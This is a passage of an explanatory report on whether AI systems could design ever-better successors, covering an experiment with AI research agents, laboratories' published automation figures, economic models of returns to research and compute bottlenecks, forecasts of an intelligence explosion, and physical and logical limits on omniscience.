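The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. They overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the program that ran them, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted before the experiment that an agent would get stuck on errors it could not resolve. People fixed that bug, gave the agents a 24-hour extension and asked for a more readable draft.

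The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got 2 and the paper on tables got 1. The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but found the later experiments badly chosen. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, one of that paper's original authors, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

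The agents gave up their best ideas too early. The agent in the persona experiment had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The one working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly because of small or artificial tests, and never went back to them although it had 110 hours left. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Criticism did not fix the papers. The agents' reviewing assistant never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same problems as the human authors. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. If an AI reviewer could reliably recognise good research, engineers could use it to train agents on tasks that cannot be scored any other way. But Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether this reviewer recognised quality or rejected everything,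 because it was never given a good paper.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with a model from another company, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in the program OpenAI provides for it. This agent found a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial ones. But it spent its $3,000 in little more than two days and failed in many of the same ways.

After some trial runs, they also gave Claude Fable 5 the full records and asked it to improve the agent by changing the surrounding code so that the same failures would not happen again. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none seemed to fix the main problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine had improved an agent's code with a much weaker model, but it had a benchmark to show which changes worked.

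The two rejected papers are limited evidence. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and had already answered the same questions in their own way in papers that took months. Kirgis and colleagues did not give any human researchers the same six days as the AI for comparison. Several members of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclosed. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, on the task because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research and how much on steadily raising scores on known measures.

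Other AI systems have had papers accepted. In 2025, one of three manuscripts from AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. But peer review is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Companies can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. Detailed objections from people who have spent months on a question are better evidence than a single acceptance, even if they come from only two cases.

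### The laboratories' own figures

The companies that build the most capable models have much more experience using them for AI research than any outside group, but they choose what to publish. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's projects in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

The share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure its share of the work. If an engineer spends an hour deciding what a program should do and Claude then writes 1,000 lines, Claude has written all the code but done only part of the work. The figure also leaves out how much code people would have written by themselves and how useful the extra code is.

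Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. This figure is closer to the claim that computers will design their own successors, but people still supervised the work. Anthropic also used its own models to rate who had led each piece, so the result depends partly on how the models judged their own contribution.

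OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still set the company's research priorities. That month, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

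Two months earlier, OpenAI had advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol helped to post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. This is the closest a leading laboratory has come to describing one of its models working on another. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page system card, its technical report on the models, does not mention this work. Luna was smaller than Sol, so it was not a more capable successor.

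Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September 2026, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. This is compatible with the 26% figure. If the shares measure time and the work Claude leads now takes none, the other 74% would still take as long as before, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace in this way, Claude would have to take over at least half of the work. This calculation ignores any help Claude gives people with the other 74% and any time they spend checking its results.

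People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a trial published in July 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and after finishing they still believed it had saved 20%.

The slowdown is out of date because it was measured with tools from early 2025. In February 2026 METR published a follow-up with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, although both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because the trial was likely to miss the people and tasks that benefited most. Some programmers had refused to take part if they might have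 to work without AI, and others had held back tasks they did not want to do without it.

The 2025 trial is therefore weak evidence about what models can do now, but it remains a good reason to distrust estimates of saved time that come without a comparison. OpenAI's estimate that it saved several weeks on Luna has no such comparison. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that no leading laboratory systematically reports how much of its research it has automated, how much compute it gives to AI-directed experiments, or how much of a new model's improvement came from AI-generated ideas. The last figure would be the most useful for judging Lanier's claim.

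### Who chooses the next model

Sarma and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that AI was already automating significant parts of AI research, but that "no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors". A laboratory could have a more autonomous system that it has not disclosed, but the companies' announcements are consistent with this conclusion. OpenAI stated that people set its priorities, and Chen and colleagues report that Anthropic identified choosing research directions as the remaining bottleneck.

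Choosing what kind of model to build is difficult to automate because nobody can score the choice quickly. Testing a faster routine takes seconds, and testing a change to post-training can take days or weeks. Finding out whether it was right to build a different kind of model may take months of work and a very expensive training run. Even then, the developers may disagree about which abilities matter.

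Chen and colleagues divide the problem into checking whether an idea has worked and choosing which ideas to check. Checking becomes easier as tests and AI reviewers improve, but someone still has to decide what to test. The agents in the Kirgis experiment had difficulty with both parts. They proposed good ideas at first, then used tests too weak to show whether those ideas worked.

Such choices may not require a person. Companies' research directors also choose with little evidence, and many of their choices fail. A system that chose somewhat badly might still make progress if it had enough compute to test far more ideas than they can.

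### The first two steps of Lanier's claim

For computers to design their own successors, a program must first be able to design a better program than itself. In a narrow sense, one now can. The Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent wrote changes to its own code, and a descendant of that agent solved two and a half times as many problems. Lanier's complaint of "absolutely no evidence" is therefore out of date, although the agent could not change the language model inside it.

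A successor in the stronger sense would be a new model more capable than the one that designed it. Agents can do a growing share of the work, from speeding up the training code to running the experiments. *A-Evolve-Training* shows that they can also complete a whole post-training project once people have prepared the tools and chosen a score. No published system has gone from choosing a design to finishing a more capable successor without people making the main decisions. For new models, the evidence therefore only partly supports the first step.

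The second step requires the successor to be better at design too. The Darwin Gödel Machine did better when improved agents made the changes, which is direct evidence for this, and STOP and FreeEvolve add to it. But all three systems left their underlying models unchanged, so they could gain only what better tools and instructions could get out of those models.

The laboratories offer weaker evidence about whole models. Anthropic's staff use Claude to help build the next Claude, and newer versions have taken on more of the work. People and models together have become better at making models, which counts as recursive self-improvement under looser definitions. But the companies also hired more people, bought more compute and learned from their rivals during the same period, and their figures do not separate these causes.

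A direct test of the second step would have a model trained by agents train the next one, with the same tools and budget the agents had, and compare its result with theirs. Shi and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model would probably do worse than the agents that trained it, because it was trained to solve logical puzzles, not to do research.

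## Whether each generation speeds up the next, 2008–2026

Lanier's "ever swifter passages" require each successor to arrive sooner than the one before. A machine that designs better than its maker might still take longer to find the next improvement, because its maker has already found the easy ones. From 2008, people argued about this mainly by comparing AI with evolution, economies and gifted individuals. More recently, economists have expressed the question in equations and tried to measure the terms.

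### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about how quickly AI could improve itself. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might overtake the rest of the world before anyone could respond. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quotes his 2008 prediction that, after a critical point, "self-improvement reaches superintelligence on a timescale of weeks or less".

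Yudkowsky's main argument was that scientific progress had not improved the human brain. Evolution produced brains and brains produced science, but each generation of scientists has used its better tools and theories with the same kind of brain. An AI that rewrote itself would improve its own ability to make improvements. He expected such a process either to die out, as EURISKO's had, or to run away, because steady growth would require new improvements to get harder at exactly the rate that cancelled the gains.

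Hanson expected an acceleration too. He had argued that farming and then industry each made the world economy grow far faster, and that another such change might make it double in weeks instead of years. But he expected a large part of the economy to speed up together. He thought most innovation consists of small improvements by many people who buy, sell and copy one another's work, so one project could hardly improve every part of itself faster than everyone else improved the same parts. He also shared Lenat's belief that a capable system needs an enormous store of knowledge.

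Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had measured how much an improved program speeds up the next improvement. Progress so far looks more like Hanson's description, since several companies have stayed fairly close together and all borrow from published research. That is weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because he was describing what would happen once an AI did most of the work of improving itself.

### Chalmers's premise and Thorstad's objection

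Chalmers defended his proportionality thesis, the premise that design ability grows in proportion to intelligence, by comparing Turing with an average person. Their intelligence differs only a little on a scale from mice to superintelligence, but Turing helped design the computer, while the average person designed nothing of comparable importance. A 10% increase in intelligence might therefore lead to a gain of more than 10% in the next generation.

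The comparison shows that a small advantage can matter a great deal at one moment, but the premise has to hold for every generation. Turing was working when the mathematics he needed had just become available. Someone equally gifted fifty years later would have found his discoveries already made.

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. His argument resembles Allen and Greaves's complexity brake, but he supported it with measurements. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had found in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also pointed out that exponential growth in computing power had brought only roughly linear gains at tasks such as chess.

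The chip figures can support the opposite conclusion. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times. Research effort grew 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings, so each doubling of effort accompanied about five doublings of the transistor count. Ideas became harder to find, but far too slowly to stop a process in which each doubling of output also doubled the number of researchers. That process was not at work in this period because chips did not supply researchers, but an AI able to do research would run on chips.

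In other fields the same calculation supports Thorstad. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that each doubling of research effort went with only about a third of a doubling of productivity. Whether each generation speeds up the next therefore depends on how rising difficulty compares with the growth in research effort that each improvement makes possible, and this varies by field.

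The point about chess has a similar answer. A system's score can rise steadily while the amount of research it can do rises rapidly, because a point on a rating scale doesn't correspond to a fixed number of hours of work. The feedback depends on the research, which is much harder to measure than performance in a game.

### A model of the feedback

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a given amount of compute, and let L be the amount of research effort. Economists commonly write

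growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is 0.5, they make progress about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 1, then each time software becomes twice as efficient, the same researchers improve it at half the previous rate.

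With a constant number of human researchers, growth slows for any β above zero. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets those computers do twice as much research, so L rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

with a new constant c. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, or in other words if the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed one. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the doubling before it.

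Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and λ is 1.

| | β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 14.3 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 57 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |

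If β is 0.8, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, and if β is 1.25, it takes about 19% more. At 0.8, infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years, so the equation must stop describing reality before then, as with Solomonoff's infinity point.

Yudkowsky was right that steady growth requires an exact balance, but a slight imbalance takes a long time to show. If r is 1.05, with λ still at 1, ten doublings take 8.7 years instead of ten. An observer with noisy data could easily miss the acceleration for several years.

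The value of r determines whether growth speeds up, but not by how much, so two studies that agree on r could still imply very different growth. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, r is still 1.25, but each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last.

### How fast language models have become more efficient

Researchers usually measure software progress by how much less compute a newer program needs to reach the same result. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A halving time of 8.4 months is a gain of about 2.7-fold each year.

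One long-running comparison gives a similar figure. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. In *The Price of Progress*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated that the compute needed to run a finished model with a given score on a test of graduate-level science also fell, by 3.2-fold a year after adjusting for better hardware.

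Other estimates are much higher or lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure of tenfold a year for all software improvements together, and one of 1.5-fold a year for the training of small models. If research effort triples each year, dividing the logarithmic growth of efficiency by that of effort gives an r of about 2.1 with the highest figure and about 0.4 with the lowest, so the choice of estimate alone can determine whether the model predicts an explosion.

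The low figure for small models also suggests that the model leaves something out. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues retrained older and newer designs at several sizes. They found that most of the past gain they could explain came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, whose advantage grows with training compute. Part of the gain that researchers had credited to better software therefore came from larger computers.

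Cunningham and colleagues show how much this could matter with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A again, from 100 to 1,000, has no effect unless T also rises. Real algorithms probably fall between this case and the simple model, but an estimate of r from years when compute grew rapidly may still be too high for a period when compute stays fixed.

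### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over some past period. If efficiency doubled six times while effort doubled five times, r is 1.2.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, has produced several of the best-known estimates. In 2025, he and Daniel Eth compared progress in several fields with the growth of their research inputs and got a range of 1 to 4. Later that year, he and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2, taken from work on computer vision. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) found 0.83 for computer chess. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) found 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision.

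Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares these with his own estimate, which is based mainly on the cost of running models rather than training them.

| Estimate | Evidence | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
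| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Four of the five central values are above one, but four of the five ranges include values below one. The estimates also share data and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent estimates would be.

Estimates of r also depend on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli uses the number of staff, which grew about 2.4-fold a year, but the same companies were also giving their staff far more compute for experiments. If that compute produced much of the progress, attributing all of the progress to staff growth overstates r. Cunningham and colleagues recommend averaging the growth of staff, experimental compute and AI labour, weighted by each one's share of a company's spending, but companies do not publish those shares.

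### Fixed compute as a ceiling

An AI that does research still needs compute to test its ideas. If better planning can replace experiments, a fixed number of computers need not slow progress much. But if every idea needs a large experiment, extra researchers will soon be waiting for computers.

Economists describe these possibilities with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Compute and labour are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. Let K be compute for experiments, give K and L equal weight, and start both at 1. Then

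if σ = 0.5: research effort = 2 / (1/K + 1/L)

if σ = 2: research effort = ((√K + √L)/2)²

This table shows effort and the growth rate of A, as a percentage of its starting value, when K stays at 1 and research labour rises with A. It uses the faster case from above, with λ at 1 and β at 0.8.

| A and L | Effort, σ = 0.5 | Growth rate | Effort, σ = 2 | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
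| 10 | 1.8 | 29% | 4.3 | 69% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 5% | 30 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.8% | 266 | 106% |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 0.1% | 2,550 | 161% |

When compute and labour are complements, effort never exceeds twice its starting value, however many AI researchers there are, so growth fades even though r is 1.25. A σ closer to 1 raises this ceiling. When σ is 0.8, the ceiling is 16 times the starting effort, which could allow a large burst of progress before the slowdown.

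If research inputs can substitute for each other, growth can eventually explode, but it slows first. It slows until software is 16 times as efficient as at the start, and returns to its original rate only when software is about 700 times as efficient. Labour provides only half of the research input at first, so doubling labour has less effect than in the simple model. A process can therefore meet the mathematical condition for an eventual explosion and still slow down for a long time.

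In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years. If the companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that suggests the two are substitutes.

By this reasoning, the estimate of σ was 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then counted compute in near-frontier experiments, each about as large as the training of the best current models. Those models had grown so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even as compute became cheaper. Counted this way, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, more researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

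The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They knew of one report on how OpenAI divided its compute between research and training in 2024, and assumed that the ratio was the same for every company in every year. They warn that if the ratio changed a lot, the result for near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong.

How much people can learn from small experiments matters more than either number. If a test with a thousandth of the compute predicts the result at full size, the same computers can run a thousand times as many useful tests. Researchers already make some such predictions. AI systems that got better at making them would raise the ceiling on progress, though not for ideas that work only at full size.

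Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies find out directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. This would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### The delay between generations

It also takes time for improvements to produce systems that are better at research. Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares self-improvement to an epidemic. Its reproduction number is the extra research productivity from a small improvement, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. An extra gain grows from one development cycle to the next if this number is above one, and fades if it is below one.

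Suppose a cycle takes six months and multiplies an extra gain by at most 1.25. The gain then needs at least about 19 months to double, no matter how much research happens between cycles. Shorter cycles would speed this up more than extra researchers would. Companies can already improve an existing model with further training instead of starting again, but a full training run can take three months or more.

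Burtsev's model also gives some support to Hanson. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each passes on enough of its gains to contribute another 0.4 to the other. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, so they could keep an acceleration going by learning from each other, even though neither could alone.

Luuk argues that the time needed for tests limits how much greater intelligence can speed up progress. In his simulations, a more intelligent agent is better at choosing which idea to test, but the test takes just as long. An agent that deliberately picks the best idea 90% of the time can be at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10% of the time. When tests took 100 times as long, even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4. Luuk accepts that tests are much faster in purely digital work,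 so his argument applies less to AI research than to medicine or nanotechnology. But some AI research requires long training runs, which make Yudkowsky's "weeks or less" hard to reach unless systems can improve without them.

### Whether the feedback already sustains itself

The models so far assume that AI does all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask what happens while people still do much of it. In their calculation an acceleration sustains itself, with no growth in staff or compute, if the product of three quantities exceeds one:

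- the returns to research, which they put at about 1;
- the increase in research effort that a more capable AI brings;
- the increase in capability that more efficient software brings.

The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. Past models suggest a value of about 6.5 for the last of the three quantities. Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, each extra point on the index would have to bring about 15% more research effort.

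Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was little evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that a newer Claude model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, and 15% a point would have required a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They think the true figure is below 9%, because staff probably overestimate the benefit and labour is only part of research.

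An average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If productivity had not changed over the first eight points, the fourfold gain would come to 19% a point over the last eight, above the 15% threshold. Nobody has measured the gain from one model to the next well enough to rule this out, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain has been rising. The value of 1 for returns to research is also uncertain. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing faster than software efficiency, the returns are below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

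Tadepalli distinguishes two ways better AI helps research: it can do a larger share of the tasks, or it can do more work per unit of compute on tasks it already does. An intelligence explosion needs enough of both. Faster work on automated tasks eventually leaves research limited by the tasks people still do, while automating more tasks on the same computers leaves less compute for each.

His central estimates are 3.45 for the returns on the share of tasks and 1.07 for the returns on efficiency, and both must exceed one for an explosion. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He says this is not the probability of an explosion, since he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. The draws are more useful for showing that the speed of progress in efficiency is the unknown that matters most. None of the fifth of draws with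 the slowest progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so it cannot show whether a shortage of that compute would stop the process.

Even if AI development does accelerate, the acceleration might be narrow. AI systems could improve quickly at optimizing software that a computer can score, but much more slowly at choosing research directions or doing other valuable work. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term. The agents that did all the engineering for two research papers, both of which were rejected, fit this pattern.

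### Forecasts

A study of views on automating AI research drew on interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Participants broadly agreed that systems would progress from assistants to autonomous developers, but disagreed about what would follow. Researchers at the leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. This may be because they see unpublished results or because they work among people who expect such growth, and 25 interviews are not enough to separate these explanations.

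*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) argues that the possibility deserves urgent preparation. Its co-authors include neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The paper reports tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI completes research projects that take people months. If AI matched the best researchers at today's running costs, one company's computers could do the work of at least millions of them.

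Using their values of r, between 1.2 and 1.9, Ho and Whitfill calculate that full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about 1.5 years. A year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This assumes that r stays in that range and that no other bottleneck appears. The result also depends on the starting pace. In the earlier example, where r is 1.25 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the pace increases tenfold in about seven years. It would do so in 1.5 years only if the first doubling took about 2.6 months.

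Chan and colleagues do not claim that an explosion is certain or that it has begun. They call the evidence on compute mixed, say there is no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow the process, and agree that productivity gains have not reached the necessary threshold. Davidson and Eth are co-authors, and the paper draws on Cunningham and colleagues' analysis, so its cautious interpretation rests on much the same evidence and does not independently confirm it.

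Other forecasts are hard to compare because people were predicting different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by METR, 2025 | Growth in effective compute triples by 2029 | 20% |
| Superforecasters surveyed by METR, 2025 | The same | 8% |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | A software explosion fits more than three years of progress into one | About 60% |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | The same, with more than ten years of progress | About 20% |
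| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI able to build its successor autonomously by the end of 2028 | 60% |

Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by software efficiency. Superforecasters are people with a good record of prediction on many subjects. Davidson and Houlden's percentages are for what happens if a software explosion starts, so they don't indicate when one might start. Clark could be right about an autonomous successor even if each successor took longer to build than the last.

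*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected the explosion in 2027. If Cunningham and colleagues' calculation is roughly right, the return on each new model would have to rise considerably within about a year for that forecast to come true.

Ramez Naam disagreed with such forecasts in his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though the company was using AI far more in its work. Such results are a better test than the share of code that AI writes. But the difference between r at 1.05 and r at 1 would hardly show after a year or two. In Burtsev's model, self-amplification can likewise begin before anyone can see it in the pace of progress, and progress can be rapid without self-amplification if companies keep adding people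 and compute.

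## Whether the sequence could end in omniscience

Suppose machines design their successors, and each generation is more capable than the last and arrives sooner. In Lanier's description, this sequence leads to "God-like omniscience", which could mean at least three things. The last machine might know every truth, it might be able to predict every event, or, in a much weaker sense, it might know far more than people do. The Greek gods were omniscient only in this weak sense, since people could still trick them.

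Hardly any of the writers Lanier was attacking predicted omniscience in more than the weak sense. Good defined his ultraintelligent machine by comparison with people, and Solomonoff took the infinity in his equations as a sign that they had broken down. Kurzweil came closest to the strong senses when he wrote that evolution moves towards the qualities of God, but he did not think it would ever reach them. A quantity that doubles every year is still finite after any number of years, so moving in that direction does not by itself bring omniscience any closer.

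In 1814, long before computers, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of everything in the universe and all the forces at work. He thought it could calculate the whole future and the whole past.

### Questions that defeat every program

Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could write another program, D, that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. D would run forever if H predicted that it would stop, and stop if H predicted that it would run forever. H would be wrong about D in either case, so H cannot exist.

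This result holds however good the designers become. If each machine computes the design of the next, the sequence of generations is one long computation, and a programmer could write a contrary program for that too. A computer therefore cannot know every truth, even about computer programs. But a machine could fail on D and still know far more about software than any person.

### Predictors that are part of the world

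This result, known as the halting problem, is about programs. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved something similar about any device that observes, predicts or remembers, however it is built. Such a device starts from a setup, such as the data and program a scientist gives it, and ends by answering yes or no. Wolpert showed that for every device there is at least one yes-or-no question that no setup can guarantee it will answer correctly.

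His example works roughly as follows. A computer will display "yes" or "no" at noon. Under the laws of physics, each possible state of the universe in which it displays "yes" leads to a particular state at one o'clock. These later states are the yes-futures. The computer has to predict whether the universe at one o'clock will be outside the yes-futures. If it displays "yes", the universe will be in a yes-future, so the right answer was "no". If it displays "no", the universe will be outside the yes-futures, so the right answer was "yes". The computer gets it wrong even if somebody has programmed the right answer into it.

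The proof covers devices more powerful than any ordinary computer. It does not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light, so in this limited sense Laplace was wrong even about a deterministic universe. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) extends the theory to what several devices, such as a group of scientists, can know jointly.

The result is strong, but the question behind it is contrived. The computer fails because the question is about its own display, which a second computer could predict correctly. Wolpert accepted that his limits often don't matter in practice, because people want answers to particular questions, and for any one question some possible device can answer it. Despite these limits, a forecast can sometimes allow for its own effects. If a traffic forecast persuades some drivers to change their route, a forecaster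 who knows how many will do so can adjust the forecast until it is right.

### How much a computer could store

A machine that knew everything would also have to store it. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the physical limits on the speed and memory of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. In quantum mechanics, a system's energy limits how quickly it can change from one distinct state to another. If the computer could use all the energy in its mass, it could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

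Lloyd's limit leaves enormous room for improvement. A laptop in 2000 performed about 10¹⁰ operations a second, some 135 doublings below the limit. At Lanier's rate of one doubling every year and a half, closing that gap would take about two centuries. But the limit is far too low for omniscience. The Earth contains about 1.3 × 10⁵⁰ atoms. Storing a single bit about each of them would take a computer of Lloyd's kind with about a millionth of the Earth's mass, and one bit isn't nearly enough to record where an atom is.

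### Forecasts and small errors

Laplace's intellect also needed perfect measurements. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow until they ruin the forecast. If errors double every two days, they grow 1,024-fold in 20 days, so measurements 1,000 times more precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. The table uses ten days as the assumed length of a useful forecast with today's measurements.

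| Precision of measurements | Length of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| Today's | 10 days |
| 1,000 times finer | 30 days |
| 1 million times finer | 50 days |
| 1 billion times finer | 70 days |
| About 3 × 10⁵³ times finer | 1 year |

A very intelligent machine could design better instruments, but nobody could build the ones in the last row. The real atmosphere may be even less predictable. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems, which could limit detailed forecasts to a few weeks however fine the measurements are.

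Many useful predictions don't need such detail. A forecaster who cannot tell whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day in 2050 can still be confident that July will be warmer than January. Feedback also reduces the need for forecasts. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without information about tomorrow's weather.

### The most intelligent agent in theory

*From AGI to ASI*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and three universities, flatly denies that superintelligence would be omniscient or omnipotent. One reason comes from AIXI, a theoretical agent that is the upper limit of intelligence under one mathematical definition.

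If intelligence is measured by average reward across all computable environments, with simpler ones given more weight, even the greatest possible intelligence is not omniscient. No agent scores higher on this measure than AIXI, a theoretical agent whose full calculation no computer can carry out. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, starts by giving simpler ones more weight, and adjusts the weights as it makes observations. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It still starts out ignorant and makes mistakes while it learns, and a specialised agent can beat it in a particular environment.

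The paper also lists limits from physics, logic, the precision of measurement and the time it takes to move matter. We can infer little from these limits about whether a particular achievement, such as curing ageing, is possible. In chess, for example, no computer can search every possible game, so it may be impossible to prove that each move is perfect, but computers have found approximations good enough to beat every human player.

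### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a more practical objection in 2008. In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, he used the word "thinkism" for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He thought people could probably build a machine smarter than themselves, but that "not much" would happen the day after it appeared.

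Kelly argued that nobody, however intelligent, could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer can run a simulated cell faster than a real one, but researchers then have to check the simulation against real cells, which still live at their normal speed.

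A reply, *Think Twice* (2013), pointed out that people often have what they need for an invention long before they think of it. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the technology to make hot-air balloons, but the first historic flight was in 1783. It also cited a study in which half the people recognised Napoleon from a picture of only 42 pixels. This example is weaker, because so little information was enough only for viewers who already knew his face.

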